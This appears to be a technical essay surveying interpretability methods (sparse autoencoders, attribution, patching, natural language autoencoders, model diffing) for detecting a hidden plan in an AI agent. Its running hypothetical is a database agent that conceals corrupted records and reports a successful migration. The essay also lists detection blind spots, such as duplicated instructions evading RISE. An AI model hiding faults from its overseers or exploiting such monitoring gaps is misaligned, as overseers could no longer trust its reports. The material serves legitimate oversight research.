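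Luo and colleagues found further evidence that ordinary autoencoders leave out lasting information. They tried to reduce an autoencoder's reconstruction error at one token by adding back some of the features that had been active earlier. This helped when the features came from the same document but not when they came from shuffled documents, so the error contained traces of earlier context that the autoencoder did not represent at the current token.

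### Features that training rewards for persisting

One remedy is to change the training objective to encourage some features to persist, as Bhalla and colleagues do in their Temporal Sparse Autoencoders. (These are different from Temporal Feature Analysis, which the conference version of Lubana and colleagues' paper calls "Temporal SAE".) Bhalla and colleagues reserve a fifth of the features for lasting information and train them to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves. The other features then fill in what is missing.

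The lasting features must also satisfy a contrastive term. Let z_t be their values at token t, and let s(a, b) be the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. For each pair of neighbouring tokens in a training batch, the term is

−log [ exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1})) / Σ_j exp(s(z_t, z_{t−1}^(j))) ]

where j runs over all the pairs in the batch, most of them from other texts. A mirror image of the same term completes the objective. The term is small when z_t resembles its own neighbour more than it resembles tokens from elsewhere. Without the comparison to other texts, training could satisfy the requirement with features that never change at all.

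On Gemma-2-2B, the lasting features changed less abruptly than the corresponding features of a similar autoencoder without the contrastive term, scoring 0.10 against 0.15 on a measure of the largest jump between neighbouring tokens. Reconstruction was nearly as good, with 75% of the variance explained against 75–76% for the ordinary autoencoders. Automatic labels were equally accurate on Gemma and slightly less accurate on the smaller Pythia-160M. These results suggest that lasting information can be given readable labels, which the predictable part of Temporal Feature Analysis lacks.

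The lasting features may also work better for steering a model's output. Bhalla and colleagues strengthened 30 features while Gemma was writing, and had another language model grade whether the text took on the intended meaning and stayed coherent. The lasting features balanced the two better than ordinary features, which often made Gemma repeat single words when strengthened too far.

When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts, most of the leading features switched on and off at the boundaries, but a few stayed active in later, unrelated texts. The researchers suggest that the model may retain past context and that their method reveals it. If so, this is close to what an investigator would want to see in the database agent, a feature from step 2 that is still active at step 43. But the researchers saw this by looking at a plot, and nobody checked whether the features that stayed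 active affected the model's output.

In one variation, the researchers extended the range of the training signal by comparing each token with a random earlier one, up to about 25 tokens back, instead of its immediate neighbour. Probes with five features then became 11 percentage points more accurate at identifying which question a token came from, but 10 points less accurate at identifying parts of speech. A similar comparison over much longer distances might suit agent runs.

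The contrastive term also has a blind spot, because it rewards features that differ between texts. A habit learned in training and active in every run makes tokens from different texts look alike, so the term discourages the lasting features from representing it. The autoencoder also adds a fixed vector to every reconstruction, and this vector can absorb anything that is the same everywhere. The habit could therefore have no feature, even though the method subtracts nothing from earlier tokens.

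### How well the split holds up

Lubana and colleagues present Temporal Feature Analysis as one example of a broader approach, and they did little to tune it. They note that a single attention layer may capture only some kinds of dependence on the past, and that the new part may be correlated over time, although the method assumes it is not.

A more serious problem is that the two parts compete during training. The reconstruction term depends only on the sum of the two codes, so it doesn't determine which one should carry a given piece of information. In successful runs, the new part dominated at first, then came a chaotic phase, after which the predictable part dominated. In some runs, the new part abruptly took over again and made the predictable part useless. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers fixed it by changing how the sparse autoencoder selects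 its features. They suggest training the predictable part to reconstruct the activation alone and the new part to reconstruct only what remains, much as a Kalman filter separates its forecast from its correction.

The split also depends on the layer. About 81% of the way through Llama's layers, the predictable part no longer held most of the norm. Lubana and colleagues propose that late layers discard context they don't need to choose the next token. If so, a plan would be easier to find in the middle layers while the agent is doing unrelated work, and it might appear in the late layers only when the agent acts on it. Whether an investigator finds a plan in the labelled part, the unlabelled part or neither could depend on the layer and on how training happened to go.

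The version that Luo and colleagues retrained performed worse than the original results suggest. With the same amount of training data for every method, it explained 62% of the variance on Gemma, compared with 73% for a standard autoencoder. Labels for its new part scored 0.78, compared with 0.87 for the standard autoencoder. The comparison may understate the method's performance, because its attention layer adds about a billion parameters and might need more data than the other methods, and because Luo and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Still, the result weakens the claim that the new part is as easy to label as an ordinary autoencoder.

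They also criticise fixing in advance which features should last. They measured how long features remained present after activation and found that Bhalla and colleagues' two groups were not clearly separated. In the Persistent Sparse Autoencoders they propose, each feature has its own learned rate of decay. A probe using the slowest 0.5% of features scored 0.79 at identifying the subject of a passage, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe using all the features scored 0.83, and one using a random 0.5% scored 0.54. Slow features were somewhat harder to label, scoring 0.79 on a separate scale against 0.89 for fast ones, partly because they tended to activate on punctuation and conjunctions instead of informative words.

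None of these experiments tested hidden intent. The closest is Luo and colleagues' study of prompt injection, which did not include Temporal Feature Analysis and concerned an instruction visible in the text, not a plan the agent hid. Besides testing detection, the researchers asked the monitoring model whether an injection had occurred and pushed its activation at the last token of the question along directions built from different sets of features. Directions built from slow features changed its answer the most, and did so consistently up to 350 tokens after the injection. The researchers point out that this result is not evidence about the original agent's actions.

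In that study, the five slow features that Luo and colleagues list as examples for Gemma have decay factors between 0.77 and 0.92 per token, so their running states lose half their strength within about 3 to 8 tokens and would be almost gone after 350. Unless other slow features decay far more gradually, most of the signal at that distance must have come from features becoming active again. That could happen only if the monitoring model's own activations still carried the information, in which case an investigator could have read it directly from the level at that point, without looking at the onset.

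## Attributing an output by comparison with a baseline

An investigator can also start at the end of a run and work backwards. Attribution methods take one output, such as the claim in the database agent's report that the migration succeeded, and divide the credit for it among the inputs, which for a language model are usually the tokens in its context. A good attribution could lead the investigator straight from step 43 to step 2, without anyone needing to know in advance which step mattered.

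If the agent never wrote its plan down, the plan is not an input, so the method can't attribute the output to it. At best, the method would attribute the output to the text that prompted the plan, such as the test output that exposed the corrupted records, which an honest agent would also have read.

### Dividing up a difference

Let f(x) be the number to explain, such as the model's score for a particular next token before it converts scores into probabilities. Many attribution methods choose a baseline input x' and divide up f(x) − f(x') rather than f(x) itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people also assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The baseline represents the absence of the cause. The paper suggests a black picture as the baseline for images and a vector of zeros for text.

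It might seem simpler to use the gradient, which measures how fast f changes when an input changes slightly. But the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although nothing except x raised f. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

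IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so x gets a credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The credits always add up to f(x) − f(x').

An input that equals its baseline value receives zero attribution, whatever the integral is, because of the factor (x_i − x'_i). Take f = 3a + 2b at a = 1 and b = 1, where f is 5.

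| Baseline (a, b) | f at the baseline | Difference to divide | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The term 2b adds 2 to the output in both rows. In the second row, that 2 is part of f(x'), which the method takes as given. The integral for b is still 2, so looking at it separately shows that the output depends on b. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients (the integral).

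For the database agent, using the context at step 42 as the baseline would give the text from step 2 exactly zero credit. A more natural baseline would replace the alarming test output at step 2 with one that reports no faults, but this creates a problem specific to omissions. Suppose we want to attribute the model's score for a report that mentions no corrupted records. The score is high in the real run because of the plan, and it is also high in the baseline run because there are no corrupted records to mention. The difference is therefore close to zero, which leaves almost no credit to divide. The test output may lower the score by 3 by revealing the fault and raise it by 3 by leading to the plan, so its total credit is about zero.

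The investigator needs a baseline in which the agent knows about the fault and has no plan to hide it. Changing words in the log won't reliably produce one, though editing the agent's activations might.

### What counts as absent

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe DeepLIFT in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The method compares each neuron's activation on the real input with its activation on a reference input, then passes the differences backwards through the network to assign credit to the inputs. It tracks positive and negative changes separately, so two causes that cancel at a neuron can still receive credit. This could help with the agent if its knowledge of the fault and its plan affect separate neurons, but an input that matches the reference still gets no credit.

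Shapley values come from game theory. To compute them, researchers add the inputs one at a time in every possible order and average the change from adding each one. They fill in the missing inputs with reference values or with values from a background dataset. With background data and f = 3a + 2b, the credit to b is 2 × (b − the average of b in the data). If b is 1 in 90% of the examples, its credit is only 0.2, and if b is always 1, its credit is zero. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced a widely used form of Shapley attribution, describes DeepLIFT's reference as "a typical uninformative background value". A standing instruction in a system prompt may be typical, in that it appears in every run an investigator has on file, but it is still informative.

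*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) illustrates the danger with a medical model. A patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, but the baseline is also 0, so integrated gradients gives blood sugar no attribution for the model's prediction of high risk. With a black baseline, it also gives no attribution to the black parts of a killer whale. Random baselines can match the input by chance, but averaging over many of them reduces the problem. A blurred baseline replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, so pixels that resemble their neighbours receive little attribution. Similarly, subtracting the previous value of a slowly varying feature leaves almost nothing.

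The article also compared baselines by deleting the most highly credited pixels and measuring how quickly the network's score fell. Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did well. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test deleted pixels by blurring them. That suggests the test favours methods that represent missing pixels the same way it does. The article does not conclude which baseline is best.

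Later work has not found a neutral baseline either. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every such method depends on assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent, and they ask researchers to report the baseline with the result. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

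Choosing a baseline is also a practical problem for language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that predicts the next token never learns an input that means "nothing here", so a vector of zeros is just an unfamiliar input. That paper's model learned to fill in masked tokens, so the mask can serve as a baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients with a zero baseline performs poorly on language models. Near the baseline, attention sinks (tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content) dominate the result.

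*LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients inside a transformer and sometimes uses the receiving token itself as the baseline. The token's contribution to its own next state is then zero by construction, so the method has to estimate it separately, for example from a run with a zero baseline. Without that correction, the method would attribute none of what a position holds next to what it already held.

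### Two copies of the same instruction

Inputs that together determine an output can each get zero credit, even when the baseline is sensible. Suppose a prompt contains the same instruction twice, and either copy is enough to make the model follow it. Let a and b be 1 when the first and second copies are present and 0 otherwise, and let f = max(a, b). Leave-one-out attribution credits each input with the change its removal causes. When both copies are present, removing either one leaves f at 1, so each gets zero credit, even though removing both would lower f to 0.

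Shapley values avoid this. Whichever input is added first raises f from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half when averaged over the two orders. Integrated gradients also gives one half each, although max(a, b) has no gradient where a = b. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the method's credits for such functions agree with those for smooth approximations, which treat the two inputs alike.

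The comparison with min(a, b), where the model needs both inputs, is instructive.

| Method | max(a, b): either is enough | min(a, b): both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Shapley values add up to the correct total, but they cannot distinguish an input that duplicates another from one of two inputs that are both required. Leave-one-out scores distinguish these cases, although their sum is wrong. An investigator who computes both can identify redundancy, because a redundant input has a positive Shapley value and a leave-one-out score of zero.

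An agent's plan may well appear in several places in its context. If the model could retrieve the plan from any of forty places, removing step 2 alone would change nothing, and each place would have a Shapley value of 1/40, too small to appear in a list of inputs with more than 5% of the credit. Removing all forty at once would reveal the effect, but the investigator would have to know which places to group. Testing every pair takes only 780 trials, while testing every subset takes about a trillion. Deleting whole blocks of steps takes fewer trials, but it also removes the ordinary work that the report describes.

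### Crediting only unique influence

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, see repeated material as a source of inflated credit, which they want to remove. Their method, RISE, splits a prompt into units such as the system instructions, the question and each retrieved passage. It scores unit C_i by

Δ_i = I(C_i; T | all the other units)

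where T is the model's next-token distribution and I measures how much C_i adds to a prediction of T for someone who already knows the other units. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives each unit a share.

Sengupta and colleagues motivate their approach with the example of a traveller looking for a café. Person A says to turn left, B repeats the advice, C says something different, and the traveller turns left. An explanation that credits all three would wrongly suggest that several independent sources mattered. The researchers want most of the credit to go to A, but their formula doesn't do this, because A adds nothing for someone who has already heard B. They prove that, in the ideal case, two exact duplicates both score zero.

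This also contradicts another of their propositions, that adding redundant material never changes the scores of the original units. If an instruction has a positive score, adding a second copy reduces that score to zero. They hope that RISE will help expose malicious instructions hidden in retrieved documents, but an attacker could apparently avoid detection by including the instruction twice.

The experiments give mixed support. The researchers duplicated, paraphrased and reordered parts of prompts from a reading-comprehension dataset, and scored explanations only where the model's output stayed the same. On their measure of how far credit splits across duplicates, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.50, compared with 0.73 for a method that removes units and 0.29 for plain attention weights. RISE's rankings were the least stable, with a correlation of 0.31 between versions of a prompt,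 against 0.81 and 0.68 for the other two. Sengupta and colleagues expected lower stability because RISE is designed to move credit away from copies. Their appendix reports much better figures for the same kinds of changes, with splits of 0.06 to 0.10 and correlations of 0.69 to 0.74, which are hard to reconcile with the main results. In a further test on GPT-2, RISE's figures were identical to those of leave-one-out, including the standard deviations, so the two probably ranked the units the same way.

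In one example, the removal method gave 92% of the credit to the user's question, and RISE gave the question almost none. Sengupta and colleagues consider this a strength of RISE, because removing a question disrupts any answer, whatever the supporting passages contain. But someone asking why the model gave that answer would surely want the explanation to include the question. By the same logic, the more an agent's context repeats or implies its goal, the less credit any single mention of the goal gets.

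RISE could still do well on step 2 if nothing later in the log mentions the corrupted records, because the test output would then be the only source of that information and its influence on the report would be unique. A variant for long contexts also suits this case, since it always keeps a window of recent text and adds the older units that contribute most beyond it. But if the agent mentions the fault again at step 20, the score of step 2 could drop to zero even though the agent's behaviour is the same. Sengupta and colleagues also define a score for groups of units, which would credit the two mentions together, but somebody would first have to group them.

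### Why this word and not that one

Another family of methods compares two outputs. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", ordinary attribution methods often give the most credit to "from", the last word before the prediction. That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but not why it is this one. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, therefore ask why the model chose "barking" instead of a particular alternative, the foil. If q is the model's score for a word, one of their methods credits input i with

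[q(target) − q(target without i)] − [q(foil) − q(foil without i)]

Anything that raises both scores equally cancels. With "crying" as the foil, the credit goes to "dog", and with "walking" it goes to "stop".

Yin and Neubig tested this on twelve kinds of grammatical contrast, such as "themselves" against "herself", where a known earlier word determines which is correct. They ranked the input words by credit, took 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant word, and averaged the results. For the method in the formula, the average rose from 0.61 without a foil to 0.65 with one in GPT-2, and from 0.64 to 0.71 in GPT-Neo. Random rankings scored just under 0.6, so the gains are modest. For most of the methods they tried, the foil helped more when the relevant word was further from the prediction, although the average distances were only a few words. Subtraction can thus highlight evidence from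 earlier in the text if it favours one answer over the other.

In the database example, suppose the plan raises the scores of "The migration succeeded" and "The migration is complete" by 2 each, and lowers the score of "Some old records are corrupted" by 3. Comparing the first sentence with the second gives the plan a credit of 0, because both leave out the corrupted records. Comparing the first with the third gives it a credit of 5. The right foil could therefore lead the investigator back to step 2, but the investigator would have to know about the corruption already to choose this one. A general foil such as "One problem remains" might work almost as well, and an investigator could try a standard list of general foils on every report.

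### What moved between tokens, and why

Attribution graphs trace the steps inside the model as well as its inputs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a network to imitate a language model's MLPs using sparse features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, they add error terms that correct the imitation's mistakes, so that its activations match the original model's exactly. They also fix the attention weights at their values on that prompt. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, and the researchers draw these contributions as a graph.

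This method needs no baseline input, so in that respect it explains the level rather than an increment. But it takes the attention weights as given. Suppose a position attends to two earlier tokens with values of 10 and 0, and its attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. It receives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and the graph attributes all of it to the first token. Now suppose the weights would have been 0.1 and 0.9 without a plan elsewhere in the context. The position would then have received only 1, so the plan is responsible for 8 of the 9 units, but the graph attributes none of them to the plan.

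Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their graphs. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off at "Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter "B" among the options but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found many cases in which this gap made their graphs essentially useless.

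A plan to omit something could easily be such a case. If the model copies information from step 2 into the position where it writes the report, the graph can contain that link. But the plan could also work by shifting attention from the corrupted records to the successful tests. The graph would then trace the positive report to the successful tests, which is accurate but omits the plan's role.

Attribution graphs also show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known names and facts suppress "can't answer" features, so the model's willingness to answer depends partly on features that are inactive. A model might likewise fail to mention a problem partly because a feature for reporting problems is suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues suggest finding such features by comparing a prompt that activates them with one that doesn't, but this again requires a good idea of what to look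 for.

### Explaining attention itself

The obvious reply is to explain the attention weights too. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do so by going back to the score that one position's query gives another position's key. Before the model turns scores into weights, each score is a product of the two activations, x_qᵀ·W·x_k, where W is a fixed matrix for each attention head. If sparse autoencoders express the activations as sums of features, with strengths a_i and directions u_i at the query and b_j and v_j at the key, the score becomes

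Σ_i Σ_j a_i · b_j · (u_iᵀ·W·v_j) + terms for bias and error

Each term shows how much one pair of features contributed. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each link in the graph, so they know which scores are worth examining.

In the Aunt Sally text, the important heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3–10% of the heads, Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunts' names. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, and moving this feature to a wrong option changed Claude's answer. These edits show that the explanations capture something the model uses, and they close much of the gap for short prompts.

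Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, pursue the same aim by identifying the low-dimensional signals in earlier tokens that lead heads to attend to them. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, present a tool for studying individual heads. It could help clarify what a head does across prompts, which is also uncertain because Kamath and colleagues label a head by its role in one prompt and don't expect it to play only that role elsewhere.

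For an agent that hides something, the most important remaining gap is competition between positions. A head's weights depend on the scores of all positions. Suppose the note about corrupted records scores 4 and the successful tests score 2, so the note gets 88% of the attention. If the plan lowers the note's score to 0, the tests get 88% instead, although their own score is still 2. An investigator who examines the tests' score to learn why the head attended to them would find nothing unusual, because the cause is the drop in the note's score. The method can also break down the note's score, including any negative contributions, but Kamath and colleagues still have to look for such inhibition by hand.

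The researchers could not determine how Claude computed the "correct answer" feature, because error terms hid the information arriving from other tokens. Their examples also leave out the effect of a token's position in the text. They suspect that they had to edit so many heads because, when one head stops attending to a token, another in a later layer compensates. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits. Testing one head at a time could therefore miss a lookup that several heads can perform, just as leave-one-out misses an instruction that appears twice.

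The published examples are a few lines long and the agent's context may contain tens of thousands of tokens, but the investigator does not have to explain all the attention in between. If the model attends directly to its plan at step 2 while writing the report, the relevant heads should link the report to that step, and the feature pairs behind their scores may show why they attended to it. If the model has instead been copying or recomputing the plan along the way, the first link may lead only to step 41 or 42, and the investigator will have to trace the plan back from there.

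## Subtracting one activation from another

Attribution can't credit a plan that the database agent never wrote down. An activation can hold such a plan, but a single activation is hard to read, so researchers often subtract another one from it. Suppose two activations share a component c and differ in the rest, so that h_a = c + a and h_b = c + b. Then

h_a − h_b = a − b

and c drops out, whatever it contained. If the two activations come from steps 42 and 43 of the same run, the plan is part of c. But suppose they come from two models that have both read the log up to step 43, and only one of them holds the plan. The plan is then in the difference, even though it has not changed for forty steps.

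### Copying activations between two runs

Activation patching compares two runs by experiment. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) illustrates it with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted one, "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart. If the model now leans towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the tower. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) scores each replacement by the share of the lost performance that it restores:

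P = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Here Δ measures how well the model does on the clean prompt's correct answer. If Δ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half of the difference.

An activation that is identical in both runs scores zero, because overwriting it changes nothing. Both prompts are questions about where a building is, so a component that only detects questions about places would score zero, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

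Researchers can also copy in the other direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting clean activations into the corrupted run shows which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into the clean run shows which ones are necessary to maintain it. If the agent's plan exists in several copies, removing one may change nothing, while adding one to a run without the plan may be enough to produce the omission. But patching in either direction can't locate something that both runs contain.

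As with baselines, changing the prompt won't reliably give an investigator two runs that differ only in the plan. *Weight Patching* (2026) also compares activations from two models on the same input, which suggests another option. If an honest version of the agent exists, the investigator can run both versions on the same log. Both sets of activations should then represent the fault, so subtracting one from the other largely removes it and leaves the plan.

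### Putting a whole activation into words

Patching shows where a difference matters but not what it means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study to turn activations into text and back. The first copy, the describer, receives an activation in place of a word in its input and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the rebuilder, reconstructs the activation from those passages alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction.

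The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to more accurate rebuilding. Nothing in this objective requires readable English. The researchers therefore start by training both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation, and a penalty then keeps the describer close to that style. They report the share of variance explained,

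1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The standard version describes everything in the activation, not just what changed, because the rebuilder has to reproduce all of it. Training rewards the describer for mentioning anything that helps the rebuilder, whether it entered the model's state at this token or a thousand tokens ago. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the answer began, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

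The average activation is still a hidden reference. The rebuilder adds a fixed vector to its output, as Bhalla and colleagues' autoencoders do, so a habit that is equally active everywhere could go undescribed.

This problem is smaller when the autoencoder comes from a model without the habit. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied autoencoders for four models, unchanged, to twelve versions of those models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The descriptions stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, so subtraction is not always needed to reveal something a model learned in later training.

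The descriptions can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred at nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The second finding helps with a lasting plan, because claims about it should recur. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises a deeper objection, which is that accurate rebuilding shows that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is correct. If the describer wrote "formal tone" whenever an agent planned an omission, and the rebuilder learned what this meant, the rebuilding would be accurate but the description would mislead the reader.

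Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction of the activation more than deleting false ones did, though the pattern was noisy in individual texts. They could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was thinking.

### From one layer to a later one

In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Anwen Hao adapts the method to differences. This "natural language transcoder" subtracts the activation entering a stack of layers from the activation leaving it. The describer receives the difference, and the rebuilder has to reproduce it. Hao tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, using all 24 layers as the stack, so the difference is the sum of everything the layers add at one position.

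The activation that enters the first layer represents only the current token, since the residual stream starts afresh at each position, so subtracting it removes only information about that token. If attention brings the plan from step 2 to step 43, the difference contains everything it brings, unless later layers erase it. Describing only layers 10 to 15 could hide the plan if attention fetched it at layer 5, because the plan would then be in both activations and cancel out.

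The rebuilt differences explained 50% of the variance, up from 12% before reinforcement learning. Hao then checked 100 descriptions to see whether the predicted continuation was plausible in context and whether the claims about which tokens the model had promoted or suppressed were correct.

| | Token claims correct | Token claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation plausible | 20 | 28 |
| Continuation implausible | 28 | 24 |

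Each criterion was met 48 times. If the two were unrelated, about 23 descriptions would meet both, so meeting one criterion did not make a description more likely to meet the other.

Different contexts can produce similar differences, which is part of the problem. The descriptions were often right that a number came next, for instance, but not about which number. They also sometimes listed a token as promoted when its score had fallen but was still high. A token whose score falls from 9 to 7 may still be the most likely next word. The describer was a copy of a very small model, and its size may have caused these failures as much as subtraction did. Hao plans to repeat the experiment with a larger model.

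### From one word to another

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing autoencoders could describe combinations of activations without further training. For analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", they added the activation for "woman" to the one for "king", subtracted the one for "man", and used the describer to describe the result.

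At the position of the word itself, 80–87% of descriptions named the target, here "queen", and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. Some targets are easy to guess from one of the added words, so the researchers also checked just the analogies where descriptions of the third word alone never named the target. In those, 77–82% of descriptions of the combined activation still named it.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the describer can describe plain differences. Adding two activations and subtracting a third leaves one copy of whatever all three share, so the result still resembles an ordinary activation. A plain difference removes whatever the two activations share, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues point out that such vectors are probably unlike anything in the autoencoder's training.

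### From one model to another

The most ambitious use of subtraction compares two models. Companies usually pretrain a model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples or tasks. In model diffing, researchers study what fine-tuning changed, much as a programmer reviews only the edits to a piece of software. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018.

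For the same text x and token position p, the difference is

δ_p(x) = h_p(x; fine-tuned) − h_p(x; original)

Both models process the same text, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels much of what they represent about it. A disposition that only the fine-tuned model has doesn't cancel, and it can appear at every position. This makes the comparison useful for detecting a disposition that doesn't start at any particular point in the text.

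*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) demonstrates this with a simple method, the Activation Difference Lens. The researchers averaged δ over the first few tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They translated this average into related words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate its effect. With the average added, a model that had learned false facts about baking answered unrelated requests with recipes. An investigating agent given these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only send 50 prompts to each model and its original.

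Blasi Núñez and colleagues applied natural language autoencoders to the same kind of difference. They studied 20 secret-word versions of each of four models, using only ordinary requests that didn't mention the word. The descriptions recovered the word for most versions, most reliably at the formatting and system-prompt tokens that come before the user's message. The activations at these positions are the same whatever the user writes, so an investigator could read the secret before the model produced any output. At positions within the user's message, success rates were mostly below 30%. The researchers counted a success if any of four descriptions contained the word, and a few words, such as "book", appeared in the descriptions for almost every model.

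They also trained an autoencoder further, with an extra reward for naming the right word. Its descriptions then contained the secret word 36% of the time, up from 9%, on secret-word versions of Qwen2.5-7B that it had not seen in this training. With a Gemma model, the rate rose only from 6% to 10%.

Secret words are an easy target because the answer is a single word. Emergent misalignment is a harder target. It occurs when models fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, also start to behave badly in unrelated areas. Agents using different methods had to work out how three such models had changed, and a grader scored their reports from 1 to 5.

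| Method | Mean grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
| Activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations) | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoders | 2.67 |
| Prompting the models only | 1.80 |

The autoencoder's descriptions tended to begin with a label for the kind of text, such as "blog post", and mentioned the bad advice only in passing. The agents took the labels to be the main signal.

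The test models may also be unrealistically easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning* attributes the traces to overfitting: when every example shares a theme, the model can improve its predictions by representing that theme all the time. The traces shrank when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. With equal amounts of themed and unrelated text, the agents' average grade never rose above 2. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A commercial agent learns from a wide range of tasks, so a tendency to omit faults would probably leave a much fainter trace than a test model's focus on cakes.

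### Features that only one model has

A plain difference mixes many changes together. A crosscoder separates them by training a sparse autoencoder on two models at once. For a given text, each feature j has one strength f_j but a separate direction for each model. Apart from fixed vectors, the two reconstructions are

h_original ≈ Σ f_j · d_j,original

h_fine-tuned ≈ Σ f_j · d_j,fine-tuned

In a crosscoder, a feature counts as exclusive to the fine-tuned model if its direction has almost zero length in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its pretrained version using a million features. Each model had four to five thousand exclusive features, most of which the researchers could not readily interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features tended to be active often and to mix several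 meanings.

Some of these features were also present in the original model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the usual training penalty, f_j × (‖d_j,original‖ + ‖d_j,fine-tuned‖), can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature contributes 5 to the fine-tuned model and 0.5 to the original. Training may drop the 0.5 because this lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error, and an old feature then looks new. To detect such cases, they measured how much each supposedly new feature helped to reconstruct the original model's activations. In a comparison of two versions of Gemma-2-2B, most of the features that the standard crosscoder classified as new failed this test.

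They largely fixed the problem by replacing the penalty with a limit on how many features could be active. The remaining features included one for false statements by the user and several for refusing requests. About 40% were active mainly on the tokens that mark the start or end of a conversation turn. This fits with where Blasi Núñez and colleagues could read the secret words most reliably.

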